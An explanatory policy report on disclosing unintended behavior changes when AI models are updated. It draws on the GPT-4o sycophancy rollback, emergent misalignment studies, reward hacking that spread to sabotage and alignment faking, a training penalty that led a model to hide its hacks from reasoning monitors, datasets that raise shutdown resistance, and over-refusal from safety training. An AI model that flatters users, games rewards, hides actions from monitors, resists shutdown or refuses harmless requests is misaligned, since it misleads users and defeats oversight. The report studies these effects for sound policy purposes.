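# Requiring disclosure of off-target behavior changes when AI models are updated

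## What an off-target behavior change is

An off-target behavior change is an unintended change in an AI model's behavior caused by an update. For example, retraining a chatbot to give shorter answers might also make it worse at writing code. Off-target changes can be harmful, neutral, or beneficial.

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which write the replies in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers keep changing them after release, while people rely on them for advice and downstream developers (companies or individuals who build a product on someone else's model) sell services that depend on them. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a policy organization that has studied 143 changelogs from AI developers, imagines a start-up's mental-health assistant that begins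 to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance after a routine update to the underlying model. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have long dealt with modified products, and with safety rules that have side effects of their own, so their experience bears on whether AI developers should have to disclose such changes.

### How developers alter a deployed model

A name like "GPT-4o" refers to several components working together. The main component is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. The others are a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), filters that screen requests or replies, and the serving software that runs the system. A change to any of these components is an update and can alter what the user reads.

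Further training changes a model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of intended behavior. How much each signal counts shapes the resulting behavior. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

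A new system prompt needs no training. In January 2026 OpenAI used one to make its model GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Filters work outside the model. OpenAI runs additional safety checks on some requests about cybersecurity or biology, and a user who does not want to wait can retry with a faster model that may be less capable. Such a filter is a safety intervention, meaning an update, or part of one, meant to reduce a particular harm.

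Serving software usually doesn't affect a model's behavior, but faults in it can. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. OpenAI's *Changelog* for September 25, 2026 records the repair of a similar problem, an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

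A downstream developer's program calls a model by name. Some names always refer to the same version, while others are moved to new versions. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change, though it also offers shorter aliases for some older models that point to the most recent version. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" names with every release and gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI offers a name, "chat-latest", for the model currently in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says customers can use snapshots to lock in a version, but the only snapshot it lists for chat-latest is chat-latest itself. OpenAI moved the name to a new model on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Its changelog notes, almost the same each time, recommend other models for production use and don't describe how the new model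 behaves differently.

A fixed model ID does not guarantee identical behavior. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) can change under the same ID, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior.

### Measuring a shift

To speak of a change at all, one needs a baseline, the earlier version against which to compare the updated model. One also needs something to measure. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, offer a definition that is simple enough to use. Pick a behavior and a measure B that gives each version of the model a score for it. Pick a threshold ε for that measure. A behavioral shift has occurred when

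|B(updated model) − B(baseline)| > ε

Their worked example is a medical chatbot. B is the percentage of emergency prompts for which the chatbot tells the user to get immediate medical help, and ε is 10 percentage points. The original model scores 85%. After fine-tuning on medical facts, it scores 90%, and the 5-point difference is too small to count as a shift. The developer then adds a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, and the score falls to 20%, a shift of 70 points.

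What this formula counts as a change depends on the behaviors measured, the threshold, and the baseline. It misses any shift in a behavior that nobody measures. With a threshold of 10 points, a 9-point fall in emergency referrals doesn't count as a change. That threshold seems lax for emergency referrals but might be far too strict for emoji use. Ciaperoni and colleagues compare each version with the one just before it. If four updates in a row each lowered the chatbot's referral rate by 9 points, the rate would fall from 90% to 54% without any recorded shift. A comparison with the original version would catch the decline at the second update.

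It also matters whether the update caused the difference. Ciaperoni and colleagues tested this with a kind of placebo. They fine-tuned a small language model on incorrect medical advice, and on 93 emergency prompts its rate of urgent-care recommendations fell from a baseline of 29% by between 8.6 and 29 points (95% confidence interval). They then trained a second copy in the same way on correct advice and found no significant change. This suggests that the incorrect advice caused the drop, rather than retraining itself. However, the confidence interval for the placebo ran from a 4-point fall to an 18-point rise, so the test could not rule out a sizable improvement.

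The formula does not refer to intention, so identifying an off-target change also requires knowing the target effect, which is the change in behavior that the developer meant the update to produce. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking lets users choose how long it reasons before answering. On January 10, 2026, an update shortened the thinking time on the Extended setting. OpenAI restored the old level on February 4 and wrote that the reduction had been unintentional. On February 3, OpenAI also slightly shortened the thinking time on the Standard setting, this time on purpose. Measuring thinking time alone could not show that the reduction was an off-target change in January and a target effect in February.

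A duty to report off-target changes depends on some record of what the developer was aiming for, and developers' stated aims can be very vague. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that they tended to prefer the new version but that it could not say exactly how the responses differed. If the aim of an update is for people to like the model more, it is hard to say which changes are off-target. This became a practical problem eight months later.

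### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Future Society cites a CNN report of a user who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and going on a spiritual journey. The model replied, "I am so proud of you." About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

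In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel "more intuitive and effective" across tasks, and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also increased sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

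OpenAI had tested the model before release. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, staff who spend time talking with each candidate model, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its Model Spec discouraged such behavior. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

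OpenAI then chose to rely on good metrics despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

After the rollout, staff watched early usage for two days. By Sunday, April 27 they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who compared the old and new system prompts on his blog, found that the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old prompt had contained a phrase about matching the user's vibe, which OpenAI later confirmed was not the cause. The fault lay in the training, and the prompt was the only part of the system that an outsider had managed to inspect.

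The April update may not have caused all of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic, in a post quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. If so, the version that served as the baseline, and to which OpenAI returned, may already have been somewhat sycophantic.

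Users had learned little of this from the announcement. The April 25 release note mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". On May 2, OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its notes had contained too little information. It promised to tell users about future ChatGPT updates, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It has kept this promise unevenly. Its entries for a GPT-5.2 Instant update in February 2026 and two GPT-5.3 Instant updates in March list improvements but no limitations.

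### What a developer knows, could find, or learns too late

How much a disclosure duty could have achieved in April 2025 depends on which side effects it covered. Developers already know about some side effects at release. When OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it warned that its tests had shown occasional small losses of audio quality, including odd variations in tone and pitch. Developers can also accept a side effect knowingly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a decision about its coding tool. In March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut long waits, although its own tests had shown that the results would be slightly less intelligent. It explained the reasons to users in the product, but they still complained, and it reversed the change in April. Reporting side effects like these takes little extra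 work because the developer already knows about them.

Developers don't know about some other side effects at release but could have found them with a reasonable search. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Judging by its account, it could have run the broader tests before release.

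Some side effects appear only once people use the model. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of responses. Anthropic's worst bug that spring also appeared only in use. A change on March 26 was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The code had passed human and automated review, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

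An unforeseeable side effect can soon become findable. When Anthropic later had its newer model, Opus 4.7, review the faulty code with the surrounding code for context, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

OpenAI could probably have found GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. It is right that no set of tests will catch everything, but it had a written rule against sycophancy, had discussed the risk, and had testers who sensed a problem. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process soon after the rollback. A duty to disclose only known side effects would have required almost nothing of OpenAI on April 25, except perhaps to pass on its testers' doubts. Under such a duty, developers that tested less would also have less to disclose. A duty to search for side effects would require more, but someone would have to decide how much searching is reasonable, and developers would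 have to keep monitoring after release and report any side effects that surfaced later. Anyone drafting a disclosure duty has to decide who must look for off-target changes, which behaviors they must examine, and whom they must tell: the public, the downstream developers whose products may have changed overnight, or a regulator.

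## How updates and safety training change behavior nobody meant to change

Many off-target changes affect behavior closely related to what the developer meant to change. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them. But some updates have changed seemingly unrelated behavior, and researchers still disagree about why.

### Why a narrow change spreads

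A language model uses many of the same weights for different skills, such as writing code and giving medical advice, so training that adjusts them for one task can affect another. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, attribute this to two properties of neural networks: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and many concepts share the same neurons. Topics that people would consider unrelated can therefore overlap inside a model.

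Developers train a model on a few thousand examples so that it can handle millions of other requests. However, a model can learn different lessons from the same examples. Suppose a developer wants a politer model and trains it on short, polite answers to cooking questions. A model that became brief about everything, including tax law, would fit those examples just as well.

### Emergent misalignment

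The most studied side effect of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on a wide range of unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and published the finding in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

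Betley and colleagues then trained another copy of the model on nearly the same code, but presented it as material for a security course. This copy showed much less misalignment. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the misalignment, and the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter.

Later researchers have found the effect in many models, though it is often weak. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In one of them, Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code in 2025, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled that rate. Nadaf could not reproduce the comparison with the security course. Versions of Qwen2.5-14B trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5%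 to 8.0% for those trained on the security-course version. The untrained baseline gave none in 400 attempts.

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure misalignment. Usually another AI model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf's grader used only about ten different values, so the reported rate mostly reflected how often it chose one particular number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially when researchers apply different graders or thresholds to the same answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The effect seems real, but estimates of its size still depend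 on the questions, grader and cutoff used.

Kaplan first tried to account for noise by comparing two samples of answers from the same model, to see how much they differed when nothing had changed. Kaplan then trained versions of two small open models on medical advice that was either all correct, all subtly harmful, or a mixture. Harmful advice moved the models toward self-interested choices and compliance with harmful requests far more than correct advice did. The shift affected only some behaviors, so an average across all the tests would have missed it.

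#### Competing explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes unrelated behavior. In the first, the model infers from its training examples what kind of author wrote them. Competent but harmful advice suggests a reckless or malicious author, and the model applies that inference to every topic. In the second, the change is a by-product of training, because some adjustments that help with the narrow task also happen to change unrelated behavior.

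To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for a "reckless speaker" inside Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same replies twice, attributed once to a dangerously reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated domains, including code. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this pattern of activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 34.6%) to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

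This is good evidence that the misalignment comes from a persona already present in the model, at least in this one model. Blocking the pattern prevented the misalignment but also kept the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a remedy.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead compares how the original model represents the training data and the test questions. If the model already represents the two as similar, the spread is not surprising, even though the questions seem unrelated to human readers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the cause as an open question. On any of these accounts, a developer who tests only the topic of the training data could miss the change.

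#### Misalignment from ordinary training

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code or bad medical advice, so the evidence from reward hacking is more worrying. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests even though it doesn't work properly. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat in real coding environments also became misaligned on six other evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to be aligned.

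The researchers then gave the model further safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterward, its answers in chat evaluations looked aligned, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. If they had tested only the kind of conversation used in the safety training, they would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety interventions have a more familiar side effect, over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it should have answered. It arises from the same kind of generalization. Safety training commonly pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model has to learn which features of a request call for refusal. If a training example asks for "step-by-step instructions for building a bomb," the words before "a bomb" could also begin a request about a bookshelf. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such harmless wording a refusal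 trigger. In the internal representations of the models studied, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests they answered.

A change meant to make a model refuse harmful requests can reduce its full answers to harmless ones by just as much. *OPIUM* (2026) tested a refusal steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more likely to refuse and requires no retraining. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector cut compliance with 320 harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%. It also cut the share of full answers to 318 harmless requests, chosen because they resemble harmful ones, from 56.3% to 38.4%. Both drops were about 18 percentage points.

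With a modified vector, the model fully answered 61.3% of harmless requests, more than it had originally. But its compliance with harmful requests rose back to 27.5%, which erased most of the safety gain. In a Llama model, the modification raised the share of harmless requests fully answered only from 39% to 41%.

Other safety interventions appear to have almost no such side effect. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared a safety-trained model with its baseline, Mistral-7B, on 913 harmless prompts. Refusals rose from about 12 (1.33%) to about 17 (1.86%). However, the automatic detector checked only for stock phrases at the start of each reply, so it would have missed a reply that sounded cooperative but left out what the user needed. *OPIUM* counted such partial answers separately, which is one reason the two sets of rates differ so much.

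Developers can influence how much over-refusal their safety training causes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on one of three kinds of reply to harmful requests: a statement of refusal, a rationale, or both. Models trained only on rationales consistently refused fewer harmless requests than the others, whether the training set had 256 examples or 2,048.

A low refusal rate can mean that a model answers even harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research questions, therefore includes 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. It also counts a reply as a refusal when the provider's filter blocks it. That makes sense from a researcher's point of view, but a rise in refusals could then come from a new filter rather than a change in the model.

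Over-refusal is so well known that a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. Anyone who trains a model to refuse more can test the model on the same harmless requests before and after the training, though the result will depend heavily on which requests they choose and what they count as an answer.

### Losing useful knowledge

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that nobody can get the model to reveal it. This technique, called unlearning, is an alternative to teaching the model to refuse. But the facts that help someone make a biological weapon overlap with ordinary biology. Kassem and colleagues also warn that removing biology content might make a model worse at chemistry, because it represents the two subjects in overlapping ways.

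Researchers applied an established unlearning method to three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to lower their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Those scores fell to 30%, while the models still got 52% on a broad exam, which the researchers took as a sign that general ability had survived. However, performance dropped in some of the exam's many subjects. An average can hold up even if a model has become much worse at the one subject a particular user cares about.

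It is hard to guess which other subjects a model will get worse at when a developer removes knowledge from it. Kassem and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick categories that seemed related to the removed knowledge, and it did far worse than a method that compared the model's internals before and after the removal. In a separate test on a model fine-tuned on insecure code, common-sense guesses about which exam subjects had declined were 46% accurate, compared with 50% for choosing at random. A developer who tests only neighboring subjects after removing knowledge may therefore miss some of the damage.

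### A penalty that made reasoning look better

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of another model, to catch misbehavior. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a training penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts, had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning what it was doing.

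Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

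A rough calculation shows why the 61% fall is misleading. Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start, and take the 26% rise as a rise in the number of hacks, to 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, roughly four times as many. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is much larger because it measures how often certain words appear, and a model can use fewer of them while still mentioning a hack.

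The penalty would have looked like a success to anyone who examined only the reasoning. The measure was close to the target effect and moved a long way in the right direction. Google could see the problem only by examining the solutions too.

For comparison, in a similar Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened without the penalty as the model got better at finding shortcuts.

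The result fits an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who deliberately penalized a model whenever another model that read its reasoning caught it misbehaving. The penalized model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Google cites its own run as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is awkward for a disclosure duty because a developer could truthfully report a 61% improvement on the targeted behavior, and readers would believe the opposite of what had happened.

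### Changes made without retraining

Developers can also cause large side effects without changing a model's weights. On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologized and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, saying the underlying language model was not at fault. The faulty code had been active for 16 hours.

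The instructions told Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI tested the instructions one by one and concluded that they had led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of declining to join in. Matching tone was probably harmless with most posts, but the result depended on what users wrote, so a test with ordinary posts would not have shown the problem.

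Days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Many observers blamed that line, and xAI deleted it on July 8, but in its apology the company blamed other instructions. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy in April, the company attributed the behavior to a part of the system that outsiders couldn't see.

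Faults in serving software are harder to notice because they may affect only some users. Anthropic's postmortem describes bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025. One bug initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

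The 2026 postmortem on Claude Code also described changes outside the weights, including a 100-word limit and a bug that discarded old reasoning. In both years, users complained before Anthropic understood what was wrong. Finding the cause is even harder for outside testers. According to Kaplan's review, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations and repeated the test two months later. The model name had not changed, but the balance between harmful and helpful behavior had reversed. Outside testers cannot easily tell whether new weights, a new prompt or a new filter caused such a reversal.

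### When the side effect is an improvement

Of the two models Kaplan trained on harmful medical advice, one, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, it behaved like a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. Its behavior changed only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as that share rose. Developers added reasoning to help models with hard problems, but here it had the useful side effect of keeping bad tendencies out of the answers. A few hundred tokens of reasoning, or a few short paragraphs, were enough to hide most of the shift.

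A developer could remove this protection without realizing it existed. Anthropic lowered its default for reasoning in March 2026, and OpenAI shortened thinking times early that year. Both were changes to speed and quality. Kaplan's results suggest that developers should retest safety whenever they shorten reasoning, with reasoning switched both on and off. Those results come from deliberately damaged small models, so they don't show that either company's change made a product less safe. Reasoning doesn't always help. In the medical chatbot example from Ciaperoni and colleagues, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning made emergency referrals collapse.

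Researchers have also hoped that good behavior would spread as bad behavior does. Some reported that a little training on good examples quickly and broadly restored a misaligned model's good behavior. Rao and colleagues tested this by repeatedly training models into and out of misalignment. Once they controlled for the length of the training responses, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared.

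Both cases matter for a disclosure duty that covers beneficial changes. A developer would need as much evidence for a welcome side effect as for a harmful one, and would have to know about the welcome one to avoid undoing it later.

### What a developer can predict

A developer can reasonably expect over-refusal after training a model to refuse, and some loss of related knowledge after unlearning. But developers have sometimes failed to foresee less obvious side effects by reading the training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The data looked ordinary, but it turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

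Ye and colleagues built a large collection of such datasets, each with about 150 prompts and answers, to find out how predictable these effects are. They searched automatically for data that looked ordinary, changed the behavior of a small model, and gave other AI models little hint of the change. They found 6,575 datasets that each raised the rate of one of eight behaviors, such as recommending drunk driving or resisting shutdown. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Most of the datasets (72%) also worked on all five other models they tried.

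They then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behavior that each would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions. Most datasets affected several of the eight behaviors, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86%.

This comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability. About two-thirds of the datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown, and GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer when it failed to identify the intended behavior. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, higher than the human experts. A stricter score counts only the behavior that each dataset was built to produce. On that score, chance is 12.5%, the human experts got 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 57%. The model still did much better than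 the experts, but it missed the intended behavior more than 40% of the time.

These datasets are unusually hard because Ye and colleagues searched for ones with surprising effects. They are also small and synthetic, and many of their effects are modest, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data has hidden side effects. Still, it shows that a careful expert can read the data and miss them, so a signed statement that "no side effects are expected" is weak evidence unless someone has also tested the model.

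Developers may have more success predicting which questions are most at risk. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before any narrow training and used it to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. Nadaf made a similar forecast from the first step of training. The forecast correlated strongly with later changes (0.77 to 0.80), but mostly because some questions were easily disturbed by any training, whether harmful or educational. A developer could use such methods to choose sensitive questions for its tests, but only from questions it had already thought of.

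Developers can't fully predict what an update will do, even if they know everything about its training data. When Ye and colleagues trained models again on the same datasets, some of the side effects did not recur. A developer therefore has to test the version it plans to release rather than rely on a forecast or an earlier training run with the same data.

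## How regulators weigh the side effects of safety rules

Safety measures outside AI have side effects too. Cleaning up an oil spill with hot water can kill marine life, and police chases sometimes kill bystanders. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), the policy analyst John Graham and the law professor Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators should look for such effects before they act. Their method, risk tradeoff analysis, separates the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the measure creates or worsens. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse more requests, the target risk might be that it helps someone build a weapon, and a countervailing risk would be that it refuses to answer a parent's question about a child's medicine.

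Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares regulators with doctors, whose treatments also do harm. He cites a study of more than 30,000 New York hospital records, in which medical care injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays. In 72% of those cases, the physician made no error. Wiener mostly blames fragmentation. One specialist may prescribe a drug without learning that another has recorded an allergy to it. Government agencies specialize as well, so an office that limits air pollution may lead factories to put their waste into rivers or landfills, which other offices regulate.

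### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener graph the regulator's choice, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. The risk protection frontier is the curve of the best combinations a society can achieve with its current technology and resources. A society on the curve can get more of one kind of protection only by giving up some of the other. Better technology can push the whole curve outward and improve both kinds of protection, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" move.

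New techniques have repeatedly given surgeons better tradeoffs. In the 1860s the surgeon Joseph Lister developed antiseptics, and in one hospital he studied, deaths from infection after amputation fell from 45% to 15%. Before that, surgeons could only decide how many amputations to risk. Antiseptics gave them better options but also damaged patients' tissue, which created a new tradeoff. Surgeons later eased that tradeoff by sterilizing their instruments with heat.

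For choosing among the options available today, Wiener offers a rule: pick the one with the largest value of

ΔTR − ΔCR

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks. Suppose one rule would prevent 100 deaths and cause 20, while a milder rule would prevent 60 and cause none. A regulator who followed the maxim "do no harm" would choose the milder rule and save 20 fewer people overall. A regulator who asked only for "more good than harm" could accept either. Wiener's rule favors the stricter one, 80 to 60. If someone then designs a third rule that prevents 95 deaths and causes 5, that one wins with 90. So a side effect can matter even when it is much smaller than the benefit, because it can change which option is best. Wiener adds that regulators should also subtract the money and effort that a rule takes away from other uses.

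### Airbags

Airbags are Wiener's main example. In 1997, US regulators published counts of the people airbags had saved and killed since their introduction in the 1980s. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Airbag | Lives saved | People killed | Net lives saved | Saved per person killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver side | 1,500 | 19 | 1,481 | 79 |
| Passenger side | 164 | 32 | 132 | 5 |
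| Both | 1,664 | 51 | 1,613 | 33 |

Airbags saved a net total of 1,613 lives, which is a strong case for them, but more than nine-tenths of that total comes from the driver's side. The passenger-side record is far worse, and all 32 people killed on that side in this count were children. A later count in the same article puts the number saved by passenger airbags at 332 and the number killed at 52, 49 of them children. Wiener also cites an estimate that a passenger airbag raised a front-seat child's risk of death by 21% to 88%.

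Counting years of life instead of lives narrows the margin in favor of passenger airbags from 5 to 1 to about 3 to 1 on the first set of figures, if each child killed lost 70 years and each person saved gained 40. Wiener also thinks it matters who took the risk. Many of the adults saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt, while the children had made no such choice, and 12 of them were babies in rear-facing seats that an adult had put in front despite warnings.

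Regulators could move along the frontier by letting carmakers reduce the force of airbags, which would spare some children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the speed of the crash or the size of the passenger could protect both groups better, which would shift the frontier outward. Moving children to the back seat is much cheaper and arguably could shift it too. In 1998 Wiener treated rules that keep children out of the front seat as a short-term fix, but *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) lists moving them to the back, together with smarter airbags, as a risk-superior move. Someone who knew only the net total would have had no reason to think of either solution, because it was the breakdown by seat and age that showed where the problem was.

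### How much analysis is enough

Looking for side effects costs money and can delay protection. If a rule would save 100 lives a year, delaying it a year for more study would lose about 100 lives, so the study is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the rule by more than that. Wiener calls the expense and delay of looking for side effects the deliberation cost, and the harm from missing them the error cost. The second half of his rule is to minimize the sum of the two.

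The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that agencies should mostly ignore side effects, since trying to consider everything is futile and other agencies will protect the interests that one neglects. Wiener accepts that analysis is expensive but doesn't trust other agencies to protect those interests. The people a rule harms may be poor, scattered or unaware of the harm, and then no agency hears from them.

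Wiener's rule is hard to apply, as he admits. A regulator needs some idea of a side effect's size to know whether it is worth studying, and getting that idea takes study. Deciding how much to study also takes effort, so the regulator must decide how much effort to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Wiener finds no mathematical solution to this problem. He suggests that agencies analyze in stages and check whether their early guesses about side effects were accurate, and that governments assign the analysis to whichever institution can do it most cheaply.

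He also warns against holding target risks and countervailing risks to different standards of evidence. Risk assessors often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the target risk but take a countervailing risk seriously only once they have firm proof of it. If both risks are uncertain, this can lead them to adopt a rule that increases the total risk.

### Do analysts count only the harms?

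The best-known criticism of risk tradeoff analysis is that it has a double standard of its own. Rascoff and Revesz (2002), in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, sort tradeoffs into four types, according to how the rule leads to the harm:

- In a direct tradeoff, the protective act itself does the damage. Workers who remove asbestos from a building can stir up fibers that would otherwise have stayed in place.
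- In a substitution effect, people switch to something else that is also risky. After regulators banned the sweeteners called cyclamates as a cancer risk, consumers turned to saccharin, which studies then linked to cancer as well.
- In a lulling effect, people take less care because they feel protected. Parents may leave medicine within a child's reach because the bottle has a safety cap.
- In a health-health tradeoff, the rule costs money, people become poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. One influential estimate was that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, in 1980 dollars, might lead to one death.

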